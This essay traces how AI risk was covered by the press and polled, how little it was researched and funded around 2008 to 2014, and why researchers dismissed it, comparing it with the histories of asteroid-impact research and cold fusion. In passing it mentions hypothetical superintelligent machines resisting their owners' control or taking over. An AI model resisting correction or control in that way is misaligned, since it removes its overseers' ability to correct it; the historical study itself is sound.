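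Readers' fears are harder to infer from a newspaper's coverage. Fast and Horvitz used the *Times* as a proxy for public opinion because no other source went back so far. But they illustrated the growing fear of losing control by quoting the 2009 story about Horvitz's own panel, most of whose members were not alarmed.

### Red-eyed robots

Reporters had covered the Singularity Institute's annual summit since it began in 2006. The *San Francisco Chronicle* headlined its story that year "Smarter than thou?" The Associated Press used "What will happen when machines outthink us?" in 2007. In 2008 *The Inquirer*, a technology news site, ran "Intel's Rattner says the machines will get us in the end" after a talk by the chip maker's head of technology. Headlines are weak evidence of what the articles said, but these are more curious than contemptuous, and none mentions a film. The organisers also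 gave two of their critics from *IEEE Spectrum*, Glenn Zorpette and John Horgan, a platform at the 2008 summit.

The coverage was much sillier in November 2012, when the University of Cambridge publicised plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype. CSER's website mentioned biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and "even artificial intelligence", but many of the news stories put AI first.

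The BBC put a picture of the Terminator at the top of *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*. Fox News ran *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University*, and Maclean's in Canada ran *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*, even though the group included a founder of Skype.

A LessWrong reader went through the 16 news stories linked in a discussion there, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films, and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only the *New Scientist* story referred to neither the Terminator nor HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The sample was small, since Google News listed 119 sources for the story, and people who already felt misrepresented had chosen it. *The Guardian* was among the other 15 only because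 of its header; the article was a sober one by Rees.

The press did report the serious argument. The BBC explained the plot of *The Terminator* first, but then quoted Price's worry about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". Fox News quoted him on intelligences that are "simply indifferent to us". Yudkowsky and his colleagues had made the same point in 2010. Readers who finished these stories could have learned it, but the headlines and pictures alone suggested a robot uprising.

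Not every outlet treated the subject as a joke. In *New Scientist*, Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012) listed robots that escape control alongside nuclear war and laboratory-made plagues. Hui's AP report, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), opened by asking whether computers could take over the world or whether that was "just the stuff of science fiction", and answered that philosophers and scientists at Cambridge thought the question deserved serious study.

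Anders Sandberg, of the Future of Humanity Institute, tried to explain on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog why robots appeared in the press coverage. He thought editors couldn't resist the contrast between staid old Cambridge and the wild future being contemplated there. Journalists illustrate ideas with familiar images, and for automation gone wrong that image is the Terminator, even when researchers have clearly explained that they mean something else. Other journalists then copy the story, and both journalists and readers learn what the subject is about from this coverage.

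Sandberg thought this mattered because of what he called the "silliness heuristic". People decide from the surface of a message whether it deserves any thought, and anything they associate with something silly seems silly too. He guessed that many would put the risk from machine intelligence in the same category as the risk from summoning demons, too unlikely to be worth looking into. He considered being so boring that no newspaper would call, and suggested "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" as a bland name for the work, but then politicians and grant-makers would not care about it either.

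Sandberg's account is plausible, but he had no measurements and belonged to the group that felt ridiculed. A few reactions fit his account, such as Michael Littman's weariness of questions about Skynet. In *Robot uprising to be studied*, Hill, a columnist for a local Canadian newspaper, found three of the Cambridge dangers perfectly reasonable and the other one "science fiction-y". But a commenter on *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI*, a page on Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers, gave a different reason. The commenter thought AI was the least likely of the four dangers to kill everyone, "seeing as it doesn't exist", and other users rated the comment "insightful". This was the common objection that the problem was too far away, and a more dignified picture would not have answered it.

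The press did not create the subject's poor reputation. Price told reporters at the time that the danger "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern" and that he wanted to advance it in "the respectable scientific community" (Satherley, 2012, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*). According to a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute who joined the LessWrong discussion, the centre's founders had run a deliberate "media splash" before it had hired anyone.

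### What pollsters asked

The period's largest opinion survey on anything close to AI alignment was about robots. For *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), TNS Opinion & Social interviewed 26,751 people at home across the 27 countries of the European Union in February and March of that year. The European Commission had ordered the survey to help "improve the image of robots", on the premise that misconceptions and fears often influenced people's views of them.

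Robots already had a fairly good public image in Europe. The European Commission (2012) announced that 70 per cent of citizens had a positive view of them, rising to 88 per cent among those with some personal experience of robots. But Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012), a summary for people who work in robotics, reported that 87 per cent had never used one. People liked the idea of robots in space exploration and manufacturing, but disliked the idea of a robot looking after their children or elderly parents, or even walking the dog.

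Many of them also worried about work. *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, a set of slides by Juretzki, compares the next round of the survey, in 2014, with the earlier one. In both rounds 70 per cent agreed that robots steal people's jobs. The share who thought robots needed careful management fell from 91 per cent to 89. The interviewers asked nothing closer to the question of control, and even this was only loosely related to it, because most people would presumably say the same of any dangerous tool.

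The interviewers had also begun by defining a robot as a machine that "can assist humans in everyday tasks", such as a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner or a rescuer after a disaster (Gnambs and Appel, *Are robots becoming unpopular?*). Someone could approve of all three and still fear a superintelligence. Opinions of robots became less favourable between 2012 and 2017, falling from an average of about 6.2 to 5.8 on a scale of 0 to 9. The decline was greatest for robots at work, which suggests that people were thinking more about jobs than about machines taking over.

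American opinion looked similar. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014) reported telephone interviews with 1,001 adults that February, for a special magazine issue on science and science fiction. Interviewers first mentioned that some books and films show technology making life better and others show it making life worse, then asked which future people expected. Even after this reminder of fictional dystopias, 59 per cent said mostly better and 30 per cent mostly worse. Respondents were warier of specific inventions, and 65 per cent thought it would be a change for the worse if lifelike robots became the main carers for old and sick people.

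In Pew's survey, 51 per cent of respondents expected computers to create music, novels and paintings as well as people do within 50 years, though 59 per cent of college graduates thought they would not. The researchers who voted at AI@50 answered a different question, so the results can't be compared exactly, but nothing here suggests that ordinary people were more sceptical of powerful AI than the experts were.

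Neither Pew nor the European interviewers asked whether machines might escape human control, and no national poll between 2008 and 2014 seems to have asked the public that. There was little polling on AI of any kind. Even the official reports on British opinion that Robohub described in *What does the UK public think about robots?* took many of their main findings from the 2012 European survey. Fast and Horvitz looked for polls to compare with their newspaper data and could cite only recent ones, including a British Science Association poll, taken after 2014, in which about one in three people saw the rise of AI as a threat to humanity. Donald Michie had asked researchers about a "takeover" in 1972, but nobody appears to have asked the public over the next forty years.

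There was therefore very little evidence that the public was alarmed. Most people liked robots and expected technology to improve their lives, and coverage of AI in the newspaper that Fast and Horvitz studied was usually optimistic. Nobody asked people about superintelligence, so a hidden fear of it is possible, but the researchers who spoke of widespread fear had no better information. They may have generalised from films and headlines, or from the questions that visitors asked them. Experts and the public do differ now. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts on 71 possible developments in AI, found that the experts consistently saw less risk, but this does not show that a similar gap existed in 2009.

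By the autumn of 2026 pollsters were asking directly about control of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll by AP and the research organisation NORC in which eight in ten American adults wanted their government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. AP's own story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), reported that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. Without an earlier poll on the same question, we can't tell exactly how far opinion has moved, and people can want the government to keep control of AI without expecting it to fail. But an AP reporter asked in 2012 whether a machine takeover was just the stuff of science fiction, and in 2026 Ortutay and Sanders described the danger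 as "once the stuff of science fiction".

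## How small the field was: papers, people and money

Finding out how much work was being done on AI risk requires counting papers, people or budgets, because headlines and opinion polls don't show it. Anyone counting must first decide what to include.

### Dung beetles and *Star Trek*

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* included a bar chart of the number of academic papers on four topics. He had searched Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, in August 2012 for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". Human extinction had the fewest papers. The chart's scale stops at 1,000, so none of the four was a large subject, but Bostrom found it "striking how little academic attention" existential risks had received compared with less important topics. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*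 said he came across as "a bit high-handed" about dung beetles.

A search like this counts the records whose title, abstract or keywords contain an exact phrase, whatever the paper is about. Bostrom's count would therefore miss a physics paper on asteroid impacts that never used the phrase "human extinction". It could also include irrelevant papers. Psychologists use "extinction" for the fading of a learned response, so a paper on "human extinction learning" would count, and a paper on mobile phones would count under *Star Trek* if its abstract mentioned the show.

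The method also undercounts work on human extinction relative to work on zinc oxalate, because zinc oxalate has one usual name and human extinction has many. Bostrom partly acknowledged the problem in a note, writing that much academic literature bears on individual existential risks, but that work on existential risk as such, or on human extinction in general, is rare. The chart is decent evidence for that narrower claim but poor evidence about AI, since none of the four phrases refers to machines.

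Reading the papers greatly changes such a count. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched Scopus and a second database for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Following citations from 11 influential papers brought the total to 2,783. After screening, they kept 383, about one in seven. Bostrom did not mention screening his results.

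### Six people and $1.75 million

In an interview carried by the Oxford Martin School, probably from about 2014, Bostrom guessed that "probably about six people" in the world were working on what he called the control problem, how to keep a superintelligence under control. He ran one of the two main groups, so he would have known most of them. But he was also arguing that more people should join, which gave him some reason to keep his count low.

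The best estimate of spending is in Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, estimating the relevant share for those that also did other things. He found that in 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did almost all of this work and spent $1.75 million on it between them. The version from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) breaks the totals down by type of work, here in millions of dollars. "Strategy" means research on how society should prepare for advanced AI.

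| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Technical, at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical, at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

The figure of zero for universities in 2014 can't be exactly right, because Roman Yampolskiy was on the staff of the University of Louisville while he wrote about confining dangerous AI, and the university presumably paid him. The company figures are even rougher, because Farquhar guessed how much time individual researchers spent on safety and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. But adding a few missing salaries would not make the field look much bigger.

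Farquhar's total of $1.75 million is compatible with Bostrom's guess that six people were working on the control problem. If an employee of a charity or university institute cost between $60,000 and $150,000 a year, that money would pay for 12 to 29 people. Some of those would be administrators, and nearly half the money went to strategy rather than the control problem itself. Even 29 people would be far below the hundred that Chalmers had called for.

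More people took an interest without making it their job. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the proposals for dealing with the problem and thanked nearly fifty people by name, including Dana Scott, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Those who commented on the draft did not necessarily agree with it.

The most useful source on the size of AI as a whole is a study that Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wrote with Jonah Sinick in early 2014. By most of their measures, AI made up about a tenth of computer science. The United States had 26,700 computer and information science researchers, so a tenth would be about 2,700 people working on AI. They also found 260,000 AI authors in a Microsoft database, but that figure presumably includes anyone who had ever published even one AI paper.

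Muehlhauser and Sinick looked at money too. In 2011 the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government agency that funds research, gave $169 million to the division that covers AI. The division had three programmes, of which one, Robust Intelligence, was for AI. They assumed that this programme received a third of the money, or about $56 million. Dividing that by Farquhar's total for 2014 gives

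56 ÷ 1.75 = 32.

So a single American grant programme spent roughly $32 on AI for every dollar that Farquhar could find anyone spending on AI risk. The two figures are three years apart, and the one-third share is a guess. The larger problem is that the $56 million leaves out American military research agencies, all other countries and private companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Presentation on AI Risk Status* described companies as the source of most AI funding and noted that their spending was hard to tally. The true ratio must have been much higher than 32 to 1. According to the same slides, Google paid more than $400 million for DeepMind in January 2014, enough to fund all the work in Farquhar's tally at the 2014 rate for more than two hundred years.

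### Where the papers appeared

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is also the best guide to where people published. It began as a report, which the LessWrong announcement, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, described as a summary of the existing literature. The announcement also said that many of the site's users had commented on drafts. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström later organised an event that led to the final version's publication in December 2014. It was the most thorough review of AI risk up to that time, and it appeared in a physics journal, *Physica Scripta*, rather than an AI journal.

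Sotala and Yampolskiy's paper has 314 references. Many have little to do with AI, because the two followed up side questions; they cite papers on computer worms, psychopathy and how pictures of thin models affect viewers. The rest are scattered across places that few AI researchers would have read regularly. Thirteen are from the proceedings of the AGI conferences, where Omohundro had described his chess robot. Nine are from the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's article and the replies, and seven are chapters of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the book that reprinted the AAAI panel's report. Yudkowsky has eight entries. One is his chapter in the Oxford book, and they cite the other seven as pages or documents on his own website, his institute's or LessWrong.

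Unlike researchers in most sciences, AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and the main ones select papers through competitive review. Only one of the 314 references, Weld and Etzioni's paper about the softbot that deletes files, comes from a main AI conference, and it was twenty years old by then.

The list does include some work from closer to the mainstream. Five papers came from AAAI's symposia, smaller meetings separate from its main conference, and most of these were about machine ethics. Two came from the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, one on reasoning from past cases in ethics and the other on learning what a person wants from behaviour that may be inconsistent. Milind Tambe, who later chaired one of the AAAI panel's subgroups, co-wrote a 2002 paper called *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published an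 article in *Science* on the moral consequences of automation.

Sotala and Yampolskiy may have missed some papers. They were also looking for proposals about AGI, so they had little reason to list conference papers on making ordinary learning programs more reliable. A count that included those would have been far larger.

### What counts as AI safety

"AI safety" has a narrow and a broad meaning. Farquhar used it for work that aims to prevent a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. He left out research on verifying, auditing or controlling AI systems when people did it for other reasons, partly because he had no good way to judge its relevance or find its budgets. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for the broadest possible definition, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including harm from biased algorithms, misinformation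 and the loss of privacy. They think many people in the field would accept this definition if asked, but often talk and act as though only catastrophes caused by future systems counted.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also favour a broad definition of AI safety. They see it as a continuation of the work that made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safer, and they worry that tying it to human extinction drives away researchers who do not share that fear.

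The narrow definition is more useful for judging how marginal the worry about losing control of AI was in 2012, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini may well be right about how people should use the term now. Someone who checked an autopilot's software was doing valuable safety work, but was not trying to find out how to stop a very capable machine from resisting its owners. The broad definition is a useful reminder that, although only six people worked on the control problem, it does not follow that other AI researchers did not care whether their systems did harm.

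Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows how much the two meanings differ. They sorted 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was "noise and outliers", which includes programs that fail on blurred pictures or learn from wrongly labelled ones. Their search of the peer-reviewed literature ran to November 2023, and "undesirable behavior" was still the least common kind. Their leading examples of it are a paper on whether rational machines would let people correct them and one on what happens when an agent can modify its own code. These questions are close to the ones Omohundro and Yudkowsky had raised. Such work probably made up a larger share of all research, because the review left out most preprints and all online forums, where a lot of it appears.

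### The same counts in the 2020s

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including the main machine-learning conferences, AAAI's annual conference and three specialised meetings on safety or ethics. They picked out papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check whether each was really about either subject. Of the 6,442 remaining papers, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

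The safety papers made up 2.8 per cent of the total, or 3.4 per cent with the mixed ones. That is far more than the single conference paper in Sotala and Yampolskiy's list, but the comparison is only a rough measure of growth, because Roytburg and Miller count work on robustness and coping with unfamiliar data as safety, and Sotala and Yampolskiy were not looking for it. The share would probably also be lower without the specialised meetings.

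The newest figures for people and money come from the EA Crux Project, a website that compiles other people's estimates, so they are good only for rough comparisons. Its *Safety Research & Resources* page lists about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, but adds that research on making AI more capable is growing faster. Its *Field Building Analysis* page lists about 500 of the 1,100 as non-technical, and puts charitable funding for 2024 at $110 million to $130 million. That is 63 to 74 times what Farquhar found for 2014, without adjusting for inflation, and it excludes what companies spend on their own safety teams.

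Modern headcounts are unreliable for the early years. People usually make them by reading staff pages and guessing, and can easily credit an organisation founded in 2010 with the staff it has today. For around 2012 to 2014, Bostrom's guess and Farquhar's budgets are more trustworthy, though less systematic.

EA Crux Project also estimates that the world now spends at least $10,000 on making AI more capable for every dollar it spends on safety. The 2014 ratio of 32 to 1 is not comparable, because it compares safety spending with the budget of one government programme, while the newer estimate uses the spending of a private industry that has grown enormously. Nobody seems to have calculated the 2014 ratio in the newer way, so it is unclear whether safety's share of AI spending has risen or fallen since then.

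## Why researchers kept away: their own accounts and the sociology of science

Counts of papers and salaries show that few people worked on AI risk before 2014, but not why other researchers stayed away. Some have since described what they and their colleagues thought. Their accounts give a respectable reason for working on something else, but that reason doesn't explain why people found the subject ridiculous.

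### What researchers remember

David Krueger began a master's degree in 2013 at the University of Montreal, which he considered the best place in the world to study deep learning. As far as he knows, he was the second person to go into AI largely because he feared human extinction. He thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might look forward to machines replacing people, or might not have thought about it much. He met some who welcomed replacement, but most hadn't thought about it.

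Krueger remembers an early conversation over drinks in which a labmate asked what would happen once someone built superhuman AI. He said he thought it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as though he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a machine would probably have large ambitions and a use for the planet's matter, but he doesn't think he convinced anyone. The others also seemed surprised that he had an opinion on the question.

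The open mockery came later, after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and newspapers took up the subject. Krueger can't recall any other particular conversations before then. He recalls one of his supervisors, the deep learning leader Yoshua Bengio, saying that the worries arose because "people read too much science fiction". Bengio sent the group's mailing list an article criticising an open letter about AI's risks. Krueger answered that he agreed more with the alarmists, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's. In the arguments that followed, he says, virtually everyone he talked to mocked him or called him crazy.

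His clearest evidence of ridicule therefore comes from just after the years when the subject was most obscure. The reaction he describes from 2013 is closer to blank surprise, which fits Yudkowsky's earlier complaint that Friendly AI went unnoticed.

An encyclopedia entry, *Shane Legg*, quotes him as saying that in the early 2000s talking about AGI "would put you on the lunatic fringe". Legg told TIME that when he interviewed people for jobs at DeepMind, he would bring up AGI and its risks to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". He also said that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose team won the 2012 image-recognition contest that made deep learning famous, had both thought him "pretty crazy" for giving human-level AI an even chance by 2028. They were objecting to his forecast rather than to a claim about risk, since someone who expected AGI to be wonderful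 could have made the same forecast.

Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis may have felt the same awkwardness. A magazine article that the Society of Petroleum Engineers republished describes him on stage in San Francisco in August 2010, stalling mid-sentence before saying "AGI". The reporter attributes the pause to this awkwardness, but Hassabis may just have been nervous.

The fullest explanation from someone who used to dismiss the danger is Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, written in 2023, a few months after he changed his mind. He had done AI research since 1986, and for most of that time he gave no thought to harmful uses because his results were so far from human abilities. He believed that human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably work quite differently from the programs in his laboratory, so he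 didn't see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for it yet. He also expected AI to bring society large benefits long before it became dangerous.

Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI. He understood the argument but went on feeling good about his own work, "somehow looking the other way". ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, changed his mind. He first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its successes. By August 2023 he was 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Hinton, who changed his mind in the same year, similarly said he had thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

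All these witnesses either worried from early on or came to worry later. People who have changed their minds tend to describe their old opinions as mistakes. Bengio now calls his "wrong and short-sighted", though in 2012 he might have called it common sense. Researchers who never thought about AI risk, probably the largest group, have nothing to remember and no reason to write about it. Krueger is also describing only one laboratory, more than ten years later. He does reproduce an email he sent his colleagues at the time of the argument with Bengio, and it is more cheerful than his later recollections. In it, he told them the study of these risks was quickly becoming respectable.

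### Which reasons hold up

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, knew of no technical research agenda, even in 2020, that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested four historical factors that might explain this:

- Protecting humanity's survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult goal for any single researcher.
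- Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm that their inventions might do.
- Most work that might help also helps with smaller problems, and authors prefer to explain it by those because they are more concrete.
- The idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational press reports kept up the association, which deterred some academics.

The list leaves out the reason Bengio stressed most, that the danger seemed so far away. His own case supports this explanation fairly well, because he began to worry once the danger looked closer, while Russell's argument had reached him several years earlier without changing what he worked on. Distance also fits the surveys, in which the most-cited researchers expected human-level AI around 2050. But it doesn't explain the ridicule well, since a geologist who predicts an eruption in 300 years may have trouble getting a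 grant but won't be thought crazy.

The field's history of broken promises better explains why researchers laughed. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 *New Scientist* article, Krueger called the main reasons "cultural and historical". He wrote that after several rounds of hype, most researchers had by 2012 stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as driving. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, thinks the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI for its first sixty years.

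Both could be right if researchers kept the ambition and learned not to mention it. That would explain why Legg's forecast got much the same reception as Krueger's warning. Researchers who knew how overpromising had hurt AI's funding were wary of anyone who said AGI was coming, whether that person welcomed it or feared it.

Krueger also accused researchers of being too quick to dismiss outsiders as ignorant. Many of the people raising the alarm were outsiders, including Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, and Bostrom, who was a philosopher. But insiders did not have a much easier time. Legg had a doctorate in AI and had won a prize for his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. Russell had co-written the standard textbook and began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, but people in Krueger's part of the field dismissed him as a representative of old-fashioned AI, meaning the methods that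 came before machine learning. His case suggests that a lack of credentials was not the main obstacle.

Bengio's remark shows that a leading researcher used the label "science fiction", but not that films had caused his opinion. He already thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and people naturally call a machine science fiction when they believe it is that distant. By 2023 he had turned against the label. He pointed out that nuclear power and spaceflight had been science fiction too, and wrote that ridiculing other people's views in this way was incompatible with an open mind. The connection with transhumanism probably did more harm than the films, because it involved the people making the argument, several of whom also hoped to live forever.

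The lack of a problem to publish on seems to me­re outsiders like an excuse, but it was probably a serious obstacle.

Bengio noted that AI researchers are used to running many controlled experiments before they draw a conclusion, and that nobody has statistics on machines smarter than people. Krueger made a similar point in *New Scientist*, saying that no safe experiment can settle whether a system will kill everyone. This helps to explain why researchers who gave catastrophe a real probability in surveys still worked on something else. They may not have known what practical work they could do on the problem.

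Problems of the right size existed but were hard to find. Weld and Etzioni turned one into an ordinary conference paper in 1994. In 2020 Critch and Krueger described 29 research directions, each with existing work to build on, but a researcher in 2008 had much less prior work to use.

Computer scientists also kept quiet about the harms of their work. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 appeal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists, who compared their field to a medical profession that wrote only about the benefits of its treatments and ignored the side effects. Hecht and the others wanted peer reviewers to make authors consider the bad effects of their work as well as the good. This habit can't explain why AI risk in particular was so neglected, because it applied to every kind of harm, yet the AAAI panel readily recommended research on privacy and crime.

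The last and most personal reason is that, as Bengio wrote, it is painful to think one's work may contribute to something terrible, and people naturally brush the thought aside. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* he compared the experience to believing you have behaved well all your life and then learning that you have been building a bomb. Krueger thinks the timing made this harder for the leaders of deep learning, because their methods had been unfashionable for years and the warnings became prominent just as those methods were starting to succeed.

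A motive like this is easy to attribute to an opponent and almost impossible to check. Bengio's testimony is stronger evidence than most because he is describing himself. But people with this conflict can still acknowledge the danger. McAllester and Legg both said openly that AGI was dangerous while trying to build it.

### How a subject becomes disreputable

Most of these reasons explain why one person would choose a different project, but not how a profession comes to treat a subject as not worth discussing. Sociologists and philosophers have studied how that happens in other sciences.

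In 1983 the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave the name "boundary work" to the ways scientists distinguish science from what they regard as non-science. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and popular lecturer, who drew the line differently depending on whom he wanted to keep out. Tyndall described science as useful and based on observation when he was arguing against the authority of religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when his rivals were engineers and mechanics. Gieryn thought that scientists draw such lines partly to protect their authority, resources and freedom from outside control.

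AI researchers in 2009 had all three of these to protect. Public alarm might have brought regulation, and more talk of thinking machines might have brought another collapse in funding. The AAAI panel's report reads like boundary work, because it traced the worry to lay people and science fiction and left out the scientists who had shared it. The boundary later moved, much as Tyndall's had, and critics found other reasons to exclude people who had little in common with film-makers or each other. Krueger remembers AI researchers dismissing Bostrom's book as "philosophy" and Russell, author of the standard textbook, as a relic of an earlier kind of AI.

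None of this shows that the critics were wrong. Astronomers also do boundary work when they keep out astrologers, and they are right to. Researchers continued the practice after AI risk became better known. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes researchers still contesting the "scientific standing" of claims about AGI. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven called a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality".

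Huw Price, the co-founder of CSER, has described a more specific mechanism. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, uses "reputation trap" for a subject with a reputation so bad, and so contagious, that mainstream researchers can't go near it. The trap works in steps:

1. A subject gets a bad name, perhaps because an early claim failed.
2. Anyone who takes it seriously acquires some of the bad name.
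3. Careful people with reputations to lose therefore stay away.
4. The people who remain already look disreputable, so colleagues ignore their evidence.
5. The lack of respectable support then seems to confirm that the subject deserved its bad name.

Price's complaint is that this reasoning is circular. New results can't rescue the subject, because nobody respectable will look at them.

Much of this fits AI risk. AGI had a bad reputation after decades of failed predictions, and many of the people still discussing it were transhumanists who published where few AI researchers would look. Sceptics could then correctly say that the subject had hardly any serious literature.

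The evidence for contagion is weaker. Colleagues thought Legg was crazy, but he sold his company to Google for hundreds of millions of dollars. McAllester remained a fellow of AAAI, and Krueger went on to a doctorate despite his arguments with Bengio. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory, whom Price quotes, said that people who had tried cold fusion research considered it "a career ender", but nobody in these accounts describes losing a career over AI risk. However, anyone who kept quiet for fear of losing one would be missing from the accounts, so the trap may have been more serious than it appears.

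Price also objects to words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which he calls epistemic slurs. They seem to describe the evidence for a claim, but they also express contempt for whoever makes it. People who can't follow the technical dispute can easily repeat them. "Science fiction" can work the same way. It accurately describes where many people first met the idea of machines taking over, but it also suggests that adults needn't take the idea seriously.

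### Asteroids and cold fusion

Astronomers who warned that an asteroid or comet might hit the Earth had the same trouble, which they called the "giggle factor". Chapman (1998), one of those astronomers, tells the story in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*. A Harvard astronomer described the danger in 1941, but little came of it. Novelists took it up in the 1970s, and a bad film called *Meteor* followed in 1979. In 1981 a NASA workshop worked out the size of the risk, but its report never came out. Some people suspected that NASA had found the subject too controversial. Chapman asked those involved and concluded that the chairman had taken on too much other work. His finding is a reason not to read too much into the AAAI panel's missing report.

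In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison about the present-day danger from asteroid impacts, then allowed them a poster. *Science* rejected a later article of theirs without review, and *Nature* published it in 1994. The NASA official in charge of space science thought the subject competed with research he preferred. The astronomers also had embarrassing allies, such as Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, who wanted to practise deflecting an asteroid with a nuclear weapon.

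Asteroid research became respectable despite the silly films, the awkward company and the sceptical editors. NASA's committee on searching for dangerous objects even took the name "Spaceguard" from a science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

The astronomers could estimate how often large objects strike by combining the number of craters on the Moon with the ages of the rocks that astronauts had brought back. An object more than a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years, or about a one in a thousand chance per century. Geologists also found strong evidence that a much larger impact had killed the dinosaurs, and eventually identified the crater.

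In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see from their gardens. The US Congress asked NASA for a search plan before the last fragments had struck. The collision did little to change the estimated odds of an impact on Earth, which astronomers had worked out fairly well by 1990, but people had now seen an impact happen. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, recalled in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) that people used to laugh and ask when the last impact was, "simply because we didn't see them".

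Even so, the change was slow. In 1995 NASA advised against starting the search because of its budget. Around 1998 it was spending $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year on looking for dangerous objects, about as much as Farquhar found the whole world spent on AI risk in 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported in 2000 that American astronomers were still struggling with the giggle factor. Lyman (2003), in *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*, quoted an official who called it their biggest barrier, nearly nine years after the collision.

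The opposite happened with cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, in a simple apparatus near room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2025) write in *Gatekeeping* that within months scientists had come to regard the claims as "disreputable, as well as false".

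Price thinks they closed the case too early, because a failure to repeat an experiment is only ever provisional. But they did have evidence. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) pointed out in reply to him that nobody had detected the gamma rays that cold fusion should produce.

Cold fusion has since gained some respectable sponsors. Google spent about $10 million on a search for it, and in 2019 the researchers it funded reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of cold fusion, though they wanted the work to continue. The European Union then gave two research teams about €9.7 million in total. Google's name made the subject safer to work on, even though its results gave no new reason to believe in cold fusion.

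AI risk in 2010 partly resembled both cases. Unlike cold fusion, it had no failed experiment against it. But it also had no equivalent of the craters left by asteroid impacts, so nobody could calculate the odds. If the comparison holds, respectable sponsors should have been able to win some tolerance and money for work on AI risk. By the same comparison, most researchers would have taken it seriously only after seeing machines do something startling, and some would have kept laughing at it for years afterward.

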